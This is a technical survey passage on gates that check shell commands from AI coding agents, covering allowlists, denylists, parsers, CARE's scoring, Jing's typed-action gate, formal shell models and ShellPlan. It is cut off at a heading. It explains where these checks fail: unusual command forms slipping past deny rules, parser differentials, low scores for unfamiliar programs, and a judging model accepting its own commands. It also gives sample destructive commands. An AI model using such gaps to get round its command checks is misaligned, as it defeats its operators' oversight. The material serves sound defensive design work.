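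The effect of an approved command can change while its text stays the same, as happened with `npm install`. Until the summer of 2026, the command by default ran installation scripts from the packages it downloaded. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running these scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. Robert, who checked the npm registry, dates the release of that version to 8 July 2026. An allowlist entry for `npm install` therefore lets strangers' scripts run on a machine with the old default, while npm blocks most of them on an upgraded machine.

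The new version of npm is an improvement, but the name of the command still isn't enough to show that it is safe. According to npm, the `allowScripts` field of `package.json` stores permissions for the scripts, so the effects of `npm install` depend on a file in the workspace as well as on the installed version of npm. The restriction covers scripts from dependencies, but a project can also define its own installation scripts. Packages whose scripts npm blocks remain on the disk, and their code runs when a test or the application loads it.

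A similar problem affects programs that run whatever command follows them, such as Anthropic's example of `devbox run`, which runs a command inside a development environment. A rule that permits `devbox run` with any arguments also permits any command written after it, including a deletion. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, which is possible because the text shows which program will start. This would not work for `pytest`, because the code it runs is not in the command.

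### What a missing entry costs

Both lists will contain mistakes, but the same mistake has different consequences in each.

| Mistake | In an allowlist | In a denylist |
|---|---|---|
| An entry is missing | needless prompt | false allow, if unlisted commands run |
| An entry is too broad | false allow | refusal of a permitted command |

The condition in the top right cell depends on what the gate does with commands that no rule mentions. If it prompts a reviewer, the reviewer decides whether to run a command that the denylist misses. If it runs them automatically, the denylist is the only check. Anthropic describes how to set this up with a general permission for Bash and a small script that rejects specific commands. People choose this setup because it produces almost no prompts.

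An incomplete allowlist is much easier to repair than an incomplete denylist. If an allowlist omits a harmless command, the user sees a prompt and can add a rule. If a denylist omits a harmful one, the command runs without a prompt, and the user may find out only from the damage. An allowlist also needs only the few dozen commands that a developer uses, whereas a denylist meant to prevent an effect needs every command on the machine that can produce it, including those in programs installed after the list was written.

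Chen and Lin collected 1,709 real denylists from GitHub. For each of seven kinds of file operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the denylists aimed at it were incomplete.

Rules about arguments are fragile for the same reason. Anthropic discusses a rule meant to allow `curl` downloads only from GitHub, which fails to match if the agent puts an option before the address or uses `https` where the rule has `http`. With an allow rule, the result is an extra approval prompt, but a deny rule written the same way would let the download through.

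A denylist is still useful against mistakes. An agent that pushes code too readily will probably write `git push` in the ordinary way, and a deny rule will stop it. Anthropic says that deny and ask rules cover the form of a command that Claude usually produces, and that they are not a security boundary around the program. An attacker who controls what the agent writes can choose a less common form that the rule may not match.

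## Analysing a command before it runs

Claude Code and Codex split a line into separate commands before comparing it with their rules. To do this reliably, a gate needs a parser, which works out the structure of a text from the grammar of its language. Searching the line for suspicious words is a poor substitute. For example, `grep -rn "rm -r build" src` and `echo "$(rm -r build)"` both contain `rm -r build` inside quotation marks, but the first only searches files for those words, while the second deletes the `build` directory.

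### Finding every command in a line

A parser produces a syntax tree, in which each part of the line sits below the part that contains it. Take this line, which searches the source files and saves the first few results:

```
grep -rn TODO "$(pwd)/src" | head > notes.txt
```

A simplified version of its tree looks like this:

```
pipeline
├─ command: grep
│  ├─ word: -rn
│  ├─ word: TODO
│  └─ quoted word
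│     ├─ substitution
│     │  └─ command: pwd
│     └─ text: /src
└─ command: head
   └─ redirection: > notes.txt
```

The line starts three commands, one of them inside an argument to another, and writes to one file. A checker that visits every branch of the tree will find all of them. But it can't determine which directory `pwd` will print, because the tree contains only what is in the text.

*safecmd* is a Python library that checks shell commands from language models before they run. It passes each command line to shfmt, a Bash parser, and collects the commands from pipes, substitutions, subshells and chains. It refuses the whole line unless every command matches an entry in an allowlist. According to *Bashxtract API*, which documents the part that collects the commands, the library uses a parser because matching Bash syntax with search patterns is notoriously tricky.

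A parser can also encounter a construct it doesn't recognise. If it skipped that construct, the gate would not check any commands inside it. *bash-ast 0.8.21*, a Rust library intended for permission checks among other uses, returns an error instead, so the gate can refuse the line or ask for approval.

Once it has the separate commands, *safecmd* looks at their arguments. Its entry for `find` shows how:

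```
find:-delete|-ok|-okdir:exec=-exec|-execdir
```

The first group lists options that the library refuses wherever they appear in the command, which a prefix rule cannot do. The second group lists options followed by another command, which the library also checks against the allowlist. A search that runs `ls` on each result therefore passes, but one that runs `rm` does not. Entries can also mark an argument as a destination. For example, `cp:dest=$-1` in *Core API*, the library's reference documentation, means that `cp` writes to its last argument. The library converts each destination to an absolute path, resolves any references to parent directories, and by default accepts only the current directory, `/tmp` and the null device, which discards its input.

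An entry without such details permits every option of the program. The default list goes beyond read-only commands to include Git commits and npm package installation, on the principle that users can easily reverse these. According to its own page, the library gives no safety guarantees, does not protect against someone trying to get around the checks, and does not replace a sandbox for untrusted code.

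### Grading by what the checker can show

A gate can return more than a yes or no. The classifier in Docs.rs gives each command one of four grades and a short reason. A *safe read* only displays information. A *bounded write* writes only to known places inside the project, such as a build cache. A *blocked* command is one of a short list of operations that would destroy the agent's own session, such as recursively deleting `/usr` or shutting down the machine. Everything else *needs approval*.

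The classifier checks each line for commands it should block and separately checks whether the line can be cleared. The check for blocked commands searches inside subshells and nested shell calls as far as it can, because a destructive command can do harm wherever it appears. To be cleared, a line must contain only plain words and a few simple ways of joining commands, with no variables or wildcards. A command that is neither blocked nor cleared needs approval.

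The grade still depends on what the programmer believed about each program. Compare how the classifier and the default *safecmd* list in *Core API* treat the commands from the session:

| Command | *safecmd* | Classifier in Docs.rs |
|---|---|---|
| `grep -rn TODO src` | runs | safe read |
| `pytest` | refused | bounded write |
| `npm install` | runs | needs approval |
| `rm -r "$BUILD/out"` | refused | needs approval |
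| `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | runs | safe read |
| `git push` | refused | needs approval |

The two tools disagree about `pytest` and `npm install`, and neither analyses the code that these commands run. The classifier grades `pytest` as a bounded write because the program normally writes test results inside the project, so an agent could run a test that empties a database without asking. The agent does need approval if it adds an option that names a report file.

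### CARE: adding up evidence

Both of these tools apply fixed rules one at a time. The checker described in *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead combines several kinds of evidence about a command into a score. It has access to the command, the locations of the workspace and home directory, and enough of the file system to follow links, but not to the user's request or the conversation.

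First, CARE normalises the command. It unwraps nested shell calls, simplifies quotation marks and decodes some common disguises, without running anything. It then parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | the riskiest construct in the syntax tree | 0.05 for an ordinary pipe, 1 for a pipe into an interpreter such as `sh` |
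| Meaning | the type of program, raised by risky options | 0 for `ls`, 0.15 for `cp`, 0.40 for `rsync` |
| Path | the most sensitive location the command uses | under `/etc`, 0.10 for reading and 0.70 for writing; 0.85 for either with cloud keys |
| Pattern | the strongest match among 139 rules for known dangerous commands | the rule's confidence, multiplied by a weight for its source |

The meaning score comes from a hand-made list of about 250 programs. For patterns, a rule gets full weight if it comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Rules from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that can be used to get around restrictions, have a weight of 0.85, and the researchers' own rules have 0.60. CARE adds the scores as follows:

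> score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

It allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. A score in between triggers a warning, and the command needs a further decision. Liu and colleagues tuned these numbers on a separate set of 1,313 commands, and describe the total score as a heuristic, not a probability.

One of their examples copies a finished build to another machine:

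```
rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/
```

The `rsync` command has a meaning score of 0.40 because it transfers files over the network. It also matches a rule about transfers between machines, which gives it a pattern score of 0.75. The other two scores are 0. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. CARE passes the command to a language model with the score and the names of the rules that matched. The model must reply with one word and is instructed to choose "dangerous" if in doubt. Here it judged the command safe.

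CARE resolves most warnings without sending them to the model. It immediately denies a command that triggered a warning if the command matches a strong rule from a public catalogue, if the program belongs to a high-risk class and has a meaning score of at least 0.70, or if the command writes to a protected path or accesses a secret. For example, reading `~/.aws/credentials` with `cat` has a meaning score of 0 but a path score of 0.85. The path score adds 0.255 to the total, which is enough for a warning, and CARE then denies the command because the file is secret.

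These extra tests matter more than they appear to from the formula, because meaning, path and pattern can each contribute at most 0.30, so no single kind of evidence can reach 0.35. Even a program in the most destructive class, with a meaning score of 1, gets only a warning from the sum if nothing else counts against it.

The formula is lenient with programs that CARE doesn't recognise. An unfamiliar program gets a meaning score of 0.35, which adds 0.105 to the total. If CARE finds nothing else suspicious, it allows the command, whereas the classifier in Docs.rs would request approval.

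### What CARE catches and what it misses

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous ones came from Atomic Red Team, a library of simulated attacks, and most of the safe ones from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands with English descriptions. They never split commands derived from the same template between the tuning set and the test set.

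CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and blocked 0.91% of the safe ones. On average it took 2.32 milliseconds per command. These are the results beside some of the alternatives:

| Checker | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 search patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer (fixed rules) | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety model) | 39.55% | 1.22% | 50.23 ms |
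| Granite Guardian (safety model) | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| CARE without its model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

Some of these comparisons give CARE an advantage. Meta and IBM built Llama Guard and Granite Guardian to judge conversations, not shell commands, and OpenClaw4Layer is the researchers' reconstruction of another team's design. The model that judged every command was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model that CARE also uses for its warnings. A stronger model might do considerably better, though it would probably be slower.

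The more important number for a gate is how many dangerous commands it lets through, which for CARE was 53 of 220. A sound gate would have let none through, so CARE can detect dangerous commands but cannot prove that a command is safe. Of the 53 it missed, 30 came from a group of 80 commands that reach outside the workspace, which many policies are meant to prevent.

A better model would not have helped with these 53 commands, because CARE never sent them to it. CARE gave 117 of the 549 commands a warning and denied 94 of those under its extra tests. It sent the other 23 to the model, which denied 20 and allowed three harmless `rsync` transfers. Every dangerous command that CARE allowed had therefore scored below 0.15.

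Lowering that threshold catches more dangerous commands but also blocks many more safe ones. In the version without a model, a threshold of 0.10 raises the share of dangerous commands caught to 96.82% and the share of safe commands blocked to 23.10%. Part of the jump probably comes from unfamiliar programs, whose minimum score of 0.105 is between the two thresholds.

The balance of errors also depends on how often an agent proposes dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues consider a case in which 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. CARE would stop about 76 of them and miss 24, and it would also block about 90 harmless commands. More than half of its refusals would therefore be mistakes, even though it would block only 0.91% of harmless commands.

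CARE did worse on commands from other sources. The published scores imply that it caught 41 (59%) of 69 GTFOBins examples that used programs absent from its rules. It caught 66 (54%) of 123 commands from Exploit-DB, an archive of published attacks. The 22 search patterns scored better overall on that archive because the attacks often contain stock destructive phrases. CARE also blocked 8% to 13% of the safe commands in these tests, some of which Liu and colleagues had chosen because they look dangerous.

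The model made CARE less safe in one experiment. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote 600 commands in response to harmful requests, and the researchers ran them in isolated containers. With no checker, 74.83% ran successfully. CARE without its model reduced this to 37.33%, but adding the model raised it to 52.50%, or 91 more commands. The model that judged the commands was the same one that had written them, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this made it accept them too readily. They recommend the version without a model where preventing harm matters more than avoiding needless refusals.

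CARE checks each command separately, so it can miss the link between a download and a later command that runs the downloaded file. Its developers say it needs a sandbox as well.

### Judging a typed action

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that reads a typed action, a record with a fixed set of fields, instead of shell text. A separate component, the realiser, first turns the command into this record. The fields include the verb (the program or operation), its arguments, and the files the command would affect after expansion. If the command names its program by path, the record also contains a digest of the program file, a short code computed from its contents.

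The realiser assigns each target a zone, which is the kind of place it is in. The experiments used five zones, including a working area that the agent may change and an area that the operating system would let it change but the policy protects. For `rm -r "$BUILD/out"`, the realiser substitutes the value of `BUILD` and follows any links before it assigns a zone, so the gate checks the directory that the command would actually delete.

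The realiser can't always list everything that a line would do, so it marks pipelines, subshells and command substitutions as undecidable. This is much stricter than *safecmd*, which would allow a search piped into `head` because both programs are on its list. The realiser does split statements joined by a semicolon or a new line. The gate checks each statement and denies the whole line if it denies any of them.

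The gate applies seven rules to the typed action:

1. If the realiser could not resolve the command, or the gate itself fails with an error, the gate does not allow it.
2. Certain verbs are sensitive, and the gate relaxes its treatment of them according to their effect, not their name.
3. The gate considers which program would run, using its name, its location and the contents of the file. A renamed copy of a known program has the same contents, so its digest gives it away.
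4. Every target must be in a zone where the policy permits the action.
5. The root of the workspace has its own protection, since deleting it would destroy everything the agent is working on.
6. The gate looks at how many objects the command affects and whether a wildcard added any of them. A command with several targets can require review even if a similar command with one target does not.
7. If the agent has declared which objects it intends to change, the declaration must cover all the objects that the command would change.

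The gate returns allow, ask or deny, with the reason. Unlike CARE, it doesn't let a low score on one point make up for a problem on another. It also accepts actions that aren't shell commands. For these, the agent supplies the operation, absolute paths and arguments as separate fields, so no component has to interpret shell syntax.

### An approval for one exact action

Claude Code can turn one approval into a lasting rule, but in Jing's design an approval creates a credential that works only once and only for the action the reviewer approved.

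The credential records the verb, the full list of arguments, the paths and a digest of the content. It also records each object's device and inode numbers, which identify a file or directory on disk independently of its name. If a reviewer approves the deletion of `/home/ana/site/build/out`, and another process then moves that directory away and puts a different one in its place, the command's text stays the same but the inode number changes, so the credential is no longer valid. The credential can be used only once, so the agent can't use it for a second deletion.

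The current implementation slows down as approvals accumulate because it reads its whole record of credentials each time it verifies a credential. With 10,000 entries, this took about 19 milliseconds on Jing's machine, or 38 if it also had to read a second record. Jing proposes keeping the parsed record in memory but has not built this.

### How well Jing's gate did

Jing wrote a table of 61 cases with the expected verdict for each and froze it before the final measurements. The gate gave the expected verdict in all 61, both with and without declarations of what the agent intended to change.

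A perfect score could mean that the gate is correct or that the cases are too easy. To see how well the tests catch faults, Jing introduced 50 faults into the gate, one at a time, and ran several sets of tests, including the 61 cases, on each faulty version, or mutant. The tests detected 46 of the mutants. Three of the other four revealed missing cases, such as a declaration whose path goes through a symbolic link. Whether the tests caught the fourth depended on which files were in the test directory.

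The third experiment ran real commands. Jing prepared 65 small scripts, 57 that the gate should deny and 8 that it should allow, and compared the files before and after each run. Without the gate, 25 of the 57 had an effect that the policy prohibits. With the gate, none did, and all eight harmless scripts ran.

The count of 25 may be too low. One script erased 47 rows of the experiment's log, but Jing's monitoring recorded no effect because it didn't cover that directory.

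The main run had no false alarms, but in that run the system stopped only scripts that the gate denied and ran those for which it returned "ask". When the system was set to stop those too, it blocked all eight harmless scripts, because the gate had returned "ask" for comments and other standard lines around the actual commands. After Jing removed these lines from the text the gate received, the stricter setting worked as well as the lenient one.

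Jing repeated the experiment, replacing the gate with AppArmor, a Linux system that limits which files a program may use. Eight of the 25 prohibited effects still occurred, partly because a process that is allowed to write to a directory can also destroy it.

The results were less reassuring on a larger set of 216 commands from an earlier Windows benchmark that could be rewritten for Linux. The gate allowed 30 commands that, according to the benchmark, it should have stopped from running automatically. Jing attributes nine of these to translation mistakes and eleven to attacks whose harmful part was in a document or script that the translated command didn't include. The other ten reflect a difference in policy, since the Windows system protected certain files by name and the Linux gate protects them by zone. Jing, who had predicted no false allows, considers only these ten to be possible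 blind spots in the gate.

All of this comes from a preprint by a single author, Jing, who designed the gate and wrote the rules, the 61 cases and the deliberate faults. Jing acknowledges that these may share the same blind spots. The results are good evidence that the gate behaves as intended on these cases. Another team would need to test it on their own commands to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

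Jing also describes the gate's limits. The gate checks each statement separately and doesn't carry variables from one to the next. If the first statement changes `PATH`, the list of directories in which the shell looks for programs, the gate doesn't account for the change when the second statement names a program. Its model of effects covers only files, so the zone rule can't be applied to network requests.

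This makes it risky to assume a command is harmless when the gate finds no target. An early version sent every such command for review. Jing relaxed the rule for commands that only print text. The gate then allowed a recursive deletion that it had previously sent for review, because the realiser had failed to extract the path. Jing restored review for any command with an argument that looks like a path.

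## Formal models of the shell and of individual commands

Jing's gate judges each statement separately, but a proof about a whole line has to carry facts from one command to the next. Take this line, with `/home/ana/site` as the workspace and no symbolic links on the way:

```
cd /home/ana/site/build && rm -r out
```

To prove that the deletion stays inside the workspace, a checker needs a model of the shell language and a specification of `rm`. In the shell model, a successful `cd` changes the directory for the rest of the line, and `&&` runs `rm` only if `cd` succeeded. With a semicolon instead of `&&`, `rm` would run even if `cd` failed, and would delete any `out` in the directory the shell was already in. Researchers have built models of both the shell and individual commands, mostly to find bugs in scripts.

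### Smoosh, an executable definition of the shell

The POSIX standard defines the shell language in 98 pages of prose. It leaves some behaviour "unspecified", a word it uses 70 times in passages about the shell. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* presents Smoosh, in which Michael Greenberg and Austin Blatt restate the prose as precise rules. Each rule describes how one small step changes the shell's state, which includes its variables, its functions, its working directory and the exit status of the last command. For example, the rules for `!`, which negates a command's exit status, change 0 (success) to 1 and any other status to 0.

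The core rules are about a thousand lines of executable code, so Smoosh is also a working shell. It reaches the operating system only through a fixed set of calls, which can be simulated to show each step a script would take without touching the machine. The simulation cannot run external programs, so it can show that a line would start `rm` with certain arguments, but not what `rm` would then do.

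Greenberg and Blatt compared Smoosh with the shells in Debian 9, using the official POSIX tests and a set of their own:

| Shell | Failed, of 418 POSIX tests | Failed, of 161 Smoosh tests |
|---|---|---|
| Smoosh | 0 | 0 |
| Bash (strict POSIX mode) | 4 | 30 |
| dash | 20 | 42 |
| yash (strict POSIX mode) | 22 | 43 |
| ksh | 23 | 41 |
| mksh | 35 | 34 |

The zero failures are less impressive than they look, because Greenberg and Blatt wrote the second set of tests themselves and used test failures to correct Smoosh during development. They also found ten bugs in the official tests. Passing the tests is good evidence, but not proof, that Smoosh's rules match the standard.

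Disagreements between shells matter more for a command gate. When a loop calls a function containing `break`, the command for leaving a loop, most shells ignore the `break` and run the function's next command. In zsh and an old version of Bash that came with macOS, the `break` ends the loop, so the next command never runs. Shells also differ when a function tries to give a read-only variable a temporary value. Bash ignores the new value, zsh uses it, and dash stops with an error. If the function is written to then delete the directory named by the variable, the shell determines which directory it deletes, if any.

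A proof based on Smoosh applies to another shell only where the two agree. Most agents use Bash, but Smoosh borrows its parser from dash, which doesn't support common Bash extensions such as tests written with `[[`. Shells also have bugs that no model of the standard would include. *ShellFuzzer* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) generated large numbers of valid and deliberately invalid scripts and checked whether mksh accepted the valid ones and rejected the others. It found eight new faults, seven of which the shell's maintainers confirmed. Two were memory errors that also affected Bash.

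### How the order of expansion decides which program runs

The standard requires the shell to substitute values first, then split unquoted results into separate words at spaces, then expand wildcards, and finally remove the quotation marks.

The order also matters between the parts of a command. Smoosh expands the command's words first, then its redirections, then the values of any assignments in front of it. Suppose an agent proposes these two lines:

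```
TOOL=echo
TOOL=rm $TOOL notes.txt
```

The second line prints the text `notes.txt` and deletes nothing. The shell expands `$TOOL` while the variable still holds `echo`, so it runs `echo`. It applies the assignment `TOOL=rm` only afterwards, as part of that program's environment. With a semicolon after `TOOL=rm`, the assignment would be a separate command that finishes first, and the line would delete the file. A checker that read each line from left to right would predict `rm` in both cases.

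Splitting can change a command's target in the same way. If `FILE` holds `my notes`, then `rm $FILE` tries to delete two files, `my` and `notes`, while `rm "$FILE"` tries to delete one file, `my notes`.

### CoLiS and Debian's installation scripts

Debian packages can include maintainer scripts, which run before or after the system installs or removes the package. They run with full administrative rights, so a mistake in one can damage the whole system. In *Mining Debian Maintainer Scripts*, Jeannerod and Treinen counted 31,302 of them in Debian's development version in May 2018. All but about 250 were POSIX shell scripts, and 10,737 were written at least partly by hand.

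Both researchers worked on CoLiS, whose developers defined a much smaller language and translated scripts into it, rather than formalising the whole shell as Smoosh does. They proved that their interpreter follows the language's mathematical definition. According to Felici and colleagues, the project has helped find numerous bugs in Debian's maintainer scripts.

The proof covers only the small language, so an error in the translation from shell could still make the interpreter run a different program from the one in the script. When Greenberg and Blatt ran CoLiS on their own tests in 2019, it passed 8 of 161, mostly because it lacked features such as assignments in front of a command. These gaps matter less for maintainer scripts than for a general shell, and a gate that escalates whatever it can't translate could also work with a small language.

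### What `rm` requires and what it changes

A precondition states what must be true before a command runs, and a postcondition states what is true afterwards. Together they form a Hoare triple, written {P} c {Q}, which means that if P holds and command c runs to completion, then Q holds. For `rm` with one path p, the result depends on the options and on what p is. Assuming the user may delete it, these are the cases:

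| Command | p is a file | p is a directory | p does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm p` | deletes it | fails | fails |
| `rm -r p` | deletes it | deletes it and its contents | fails |
| `rm -f p` | deletes it | fails | succeeds, changes nothing |
| `rm -r -f p` | deletes it | deletes it and its contents | succeeds, changes nothing |

Each cell corresponds to a triple, for example:

> { p is a directory } `rm -r p` { p does not exist, and the exit status is 0 }

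This triple is true but too weak to prove the command safe, because it would also be true of a program that deleted p and then erased the rest of the disk. The postcondition must also include the condition that everything outside p is unchanged, which is the more important part for a policy about deletion.

A specification also has to cover failure. SaSh, the analyser from Lazarek and colleagues, models a failed `rm` as changing nothing. But if `rm -r` reaches a file it lacks permission to delete, it may already have deleted hundreds of others. The developers chose this simplification because `rm a b c` can fail on any combination of the three files, and tracking every combination would quickly overwhelm the analysis. For a gate, one loose postcondition would be enough: after `rm -r p` fails, any part of the contents of `p` may be gone and everything else is unchanged.

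### Reasoning about every value at once

Shseer uses such specifications for symbolic execution. This means running a script on symbols that stand for unknown values, while collecting the conditions that those values must satisfy. Lazarek and colleagues illustrate the method with a script that deletes a path and then reads a file below it:

```
rm -r "$1"
cat "$1/config"
```

1. `$1` is the first argument given to the script. The analyser replaces it with a symbol x, which can be any path.
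2. The precondition of `rm -r` is that x exists, and its postcondition is that x no longer exists.
3. The precondition of `cat` is that `x/config` is a file, which requires x to be a directory.
4. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, finds none that satisfy both. After a successful deletion, `cat` therefore fails for every x.

A gate could use the same method to look for violations. It would collect the conditions for a command, add the condition that something outside the workspace changes, and run the solver. If no state satisfies all the conditions, the command is safe under the model.

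For each unknown string, SaSh records only how many words the shell might split it into and any fixed text at its start and end. For `rm $1/usr`, it records that `$1/usr` ends in `/usr` and may become several words. If `$1` is `old` followed by a space, the command becomes `rm old /usr`, which names a system directory. In 2001, code of this kind in Apple's iTunes updater erased users' drives.

Reasoning about meaning also makes a checker less sensitive to how a line is written. ShellCheck, which matches known patterns, gave a relevant warning for 42 of the 116 documented bugs on which the researchers tested SaSh. When the researchers rewrote the programs containing those 42 bugs to look different but behave the same, SaSh found all 42 bugs and ShellCheck found none.

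The main difficulty with symbolic execution is the number of paths. Every command can succeed or fail, so twenty commands in a row can produce about a million combinations. The Steam script has 83 explicit branching points before its faulty deletion, but SaSh found the fault in 4.8 seconds because it first followed the branches that contain destructive commands and generally assumed that commands succeed. By default, SaSh follows a loop for only three passes unless it can tell how many there will be, so a gate with the same limit could approve a loop whose fourth pass deletes the wrong directory.

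### A proof sent along with the command

An agent could write out the reasoning itself and submit it with the command, as in proof-carrying code. For the line at the start of this section, the proof would consist of statements placed between the commands:

```
{ no directory on the path is a symbolic link }
cd /home/ana/site/build
{ cd succeeded, and the shell is in /home/ana/site/build }
rm -r out
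{ everything outside /home/ana/site/build/out is unchanged }
```

The gate would check the first statement against the disk, the second against the specification of `cd`, and the third against that of `rm`. It would use the rule for `&&` to derive that nothing is deleted if `cd` fails. If the agent had written a semicolon instead, `rm` could run after a failed `cd`, so the second statement would no longer follow and the gate would reject the proof.

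The gate needs specifications from a trusted source, not from the agent. If the agent could falsely declare that an unfamiliar program writes no files, it could use that claim in a valid proof that running the program is safe. Lazarek and colleagues face a similar problem with specifications written by non-experts, and suggest testing them by running the command in isolation and recording what it does.

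### Mining specifications by running the program

Writing specifications by hand is slow, and different versions of a program may need different ones. *Caruca* describes a system that produces them automatically, in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the program's manual and lists its options and arguments, with a type for each, such as path or integer. The model has no part in the later steps.
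2. Caruca generates commands with up to four options and pairs each with different starting conditions. A path may be a file, an empty directory, a directory with one entry, or missing, for example. For `rm` alone this gives 8,749,056 combinations.
3. It runs each combination in an isolated copy of the file system, recording the relevant system calls and comparing the files before and after.
4. It turns the starting conditions into a precondition and the observed changes into a postcondition.

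Caruca generalises each specification from many experiments. The specification would be wrong if a program behaved differently when given five files and Caruca had only tested it with fewer.

Caruca's developers compared the specifications it mined with ones that experts had written for 60 commands, and Caruca was right on 59. The exception was Git, whose behaviour depends on the contents of a repository, which Caruca doesn't model. With the mined specifications, Shseer found the bugs in all 12 of its test scripts. Some of the handwritten specifications were wrong. One described `grep` as processing each line independently, which is false when an option makes it count matches.

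The language model made no mistakes in its part for 116 of 120 commands. The developers call the mistakes it did make non-catastrophic, which is reasonable for their purposes but less so for a gate. For `sort`, the model missed three options, one of which names a compression program for `sort` to run. A gate using that specification should refuse any option missing from it, since such an option may start another program.

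Coverage is harder to judge. The developers collected 666,468 commands from shell scripts on GitHub and counted how many Caruca had tried:

| What counts as the same command | Share covered |
|---|---|
| Identical text | 10% |
| Also ignoring the order of options and the particular paths and integers | 18% |
| Also ignoring the particular text of other arguments | 94% |
| Also ignoring the number of arguments | 97.78% |

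Most of the coverage comes from the third row, which relies on the assumption that the text of an argument doesn't affect what a command does. That is reasonable for `echo` but not for `xargs`, which runs the command given in its arguments. When the developers made this assumption only for commands that print or filter text, the number of matches fell to 236,048, or about 35%. People also wrote the scripts, and agents may use a different mix of commands.

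If Caruca considered at most two options per command, which covers more than 99% of the commands in the collection, it would finish 103 of the 120 programs within an hour each and all but one within a day, though some of these times are projections. A team could run this analysis once for each version of a program, but it takes too long for a gate to run while an agent waits. Caruca can also examine a single command with fixed options, which takes far fewer runs.

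### What the models leave out

Even a library of several hundred specifications would omit programs that agents run every day. A project's own build script, for example, has no manual for a language model to read. A gate can analyse the script if it is written in shell, but it needs a specification for every program the script calls and has to escalate if one is missing.

Specifications of even well-known programs can miss the effects of configuration files. Git reads settings from the repository and the user's home directory, and some of them name other programs for Git to start. A specification of `git` that covers only options and arguments would therefore be wrong on some machines. A correct precondition would have to include the relevant settings, and the gate would have to read them before each command.

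Environment variables cause similar problems, and Caruca doesn't vary them. For example, `CDPATH` lists directories in which the shell looks for the target of `cd`. If a user has set it to `/home/ana/old-site`, then `cd build && rm -r out` may enter the old project's `build` directory and delete `out` there, even if the current directory also has a `build`. The full path in the earlier example avoids this. `PATH` matters even more because it determines which file the shell runs as `rm`. `rm` may also be a function defined earlier in the session, so a proof has to establish that `rm` runs the program that the specification describes.

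All of these models also simplify what happens when several processes run at once. Smoosh's simulation follows a single fixed schedule, and SaSh treats a background job as if it finished before the next command started. Consider a line that copies a report in the background and then deletes the original:

```
cp report.txt backup/ & rm report.txt
```

In SaSh's model, the copy finishes before the deletion begins. On a real machine, `rm` may run first, and the report is lost. Processes outside the command, such as an editor, a test runner or a second agent, can also make a precondition false after the gate has checked it.

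## Executing only the plan that was checked

Even with a correct specification of every program, a gate can approve one command while the shell runs another. Most gates parse a command line, check the result, and then pass the original text to a shell, which may parse it differently, as Li found in tests of eight coding agents. Ali and Smith call such a disagreement a parser differential in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, and note that it is hard to detect, partly because it is difficult to prove two parsers equivalent.

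A better parser makes such disagreements rarer, but its developers could rule them out only by proving that it agrees with the shell on every possible line. Some designs avoid the problem by checking the command after the shell has parsed it. OpenAI's *codex shell tool mcp* describes a version of Bash that intercepts each request to start a program, so the check uses the full path of the program about to run. *Tether* (2026) runs the whole command provisionally, traces its system calls and keeps the effects only if the policy allows them.

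ShellPlan, the gate that Li built in response to the test results, works without a shell. It translates the line once into a plan, checks every step, and then starts the programs itself.

### From a line to a plan

Suppose an agent wants a sorted list of the TODO comments in a project, without duplicates:

```
grep -rn TODO src | sort | uniq
```

(There won't be any duplicates, because `grep` puts a file name and line number in front of every match, but the line is typical of how people chain small tools.)

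ShellPlan accepts only a strict subset of Bash. For a line s, its compiler returns either Escalate(r), where r is the reason for sending the line to a reviewer, or a plan P. A plan is a single command or several smaller plans joined by operators such as `;`, `&&` and `|`. Each command c has three parts:

> c = ⟨A, w₀ w₁ … wₙ, R⟩

A holds any variable assignments in front of the command, w₀ is the program's name, w₁ to wₙ are its arguments, and R lists its redirections. The arguments may contain variables, wildcards and nested commands, and each nested command is a smaller plan. The program's name has to be fixed text, so a line such as `$TOOL notes.txt`, which takes the program's name from a variable, never becomes a plan.

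The example compiles to three commands in a pipeline:

```
pipeline
├─ ⟨ none, grep -rn TODO src, none ⟩
├─ ⟨ none, sort, none ⟩
└─ ⟨ none, uniq, none ⟩
```

This looks much like the syntax trees that other gates build, but ShellPlan runs the tree. The other gates discard theirs after checking it and send the command text to Bash.

Before it starts anything, ShellPlan checks every command in the plan, including nested ones, against five conditions:

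1. The policy permits the program, and the program is not an interpreter or another tool that runs code given to it. The policy here permits `grep`, `sort` and `uniq`.
2. If the program has a specification, its arguments fit. ShellPlan reads `-rn` as the two options `-r` and `-n`, as `grep` does, and finds both on the list for `grep`. The other two programs have no arguments.
3. Any assignments in front of the command set only harmless variables, such as the language or time zone. There are none here.
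4. Any redirections lead to permitted places. There are none here either.
5. No command that runs at the same time as Git in a pipeline writes a file or is a program without a specification. The line doesn't use Git.

All five hold, so ShellPlan authorizes the plan. It then finds each program's file and confirms that it is outside the workspace, so that a planted program called `grep` cannot run in place of the real one. Finally, it connects the three programs with pipes and starts each with `execve`, the system call that loads a program with a finished list of arguments, so no shell reads the line again. `grep` receives the items `grep`, `-rn`, `TODO` and `src`.

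Jing's gate also avoids assessing raw shell text, but it marks every pipeline as undecidable. ShellPlan can accept this one because it builds the pipeline itself, which leaves no doubt about which programs are in it.

### Checks that wait until the program starts

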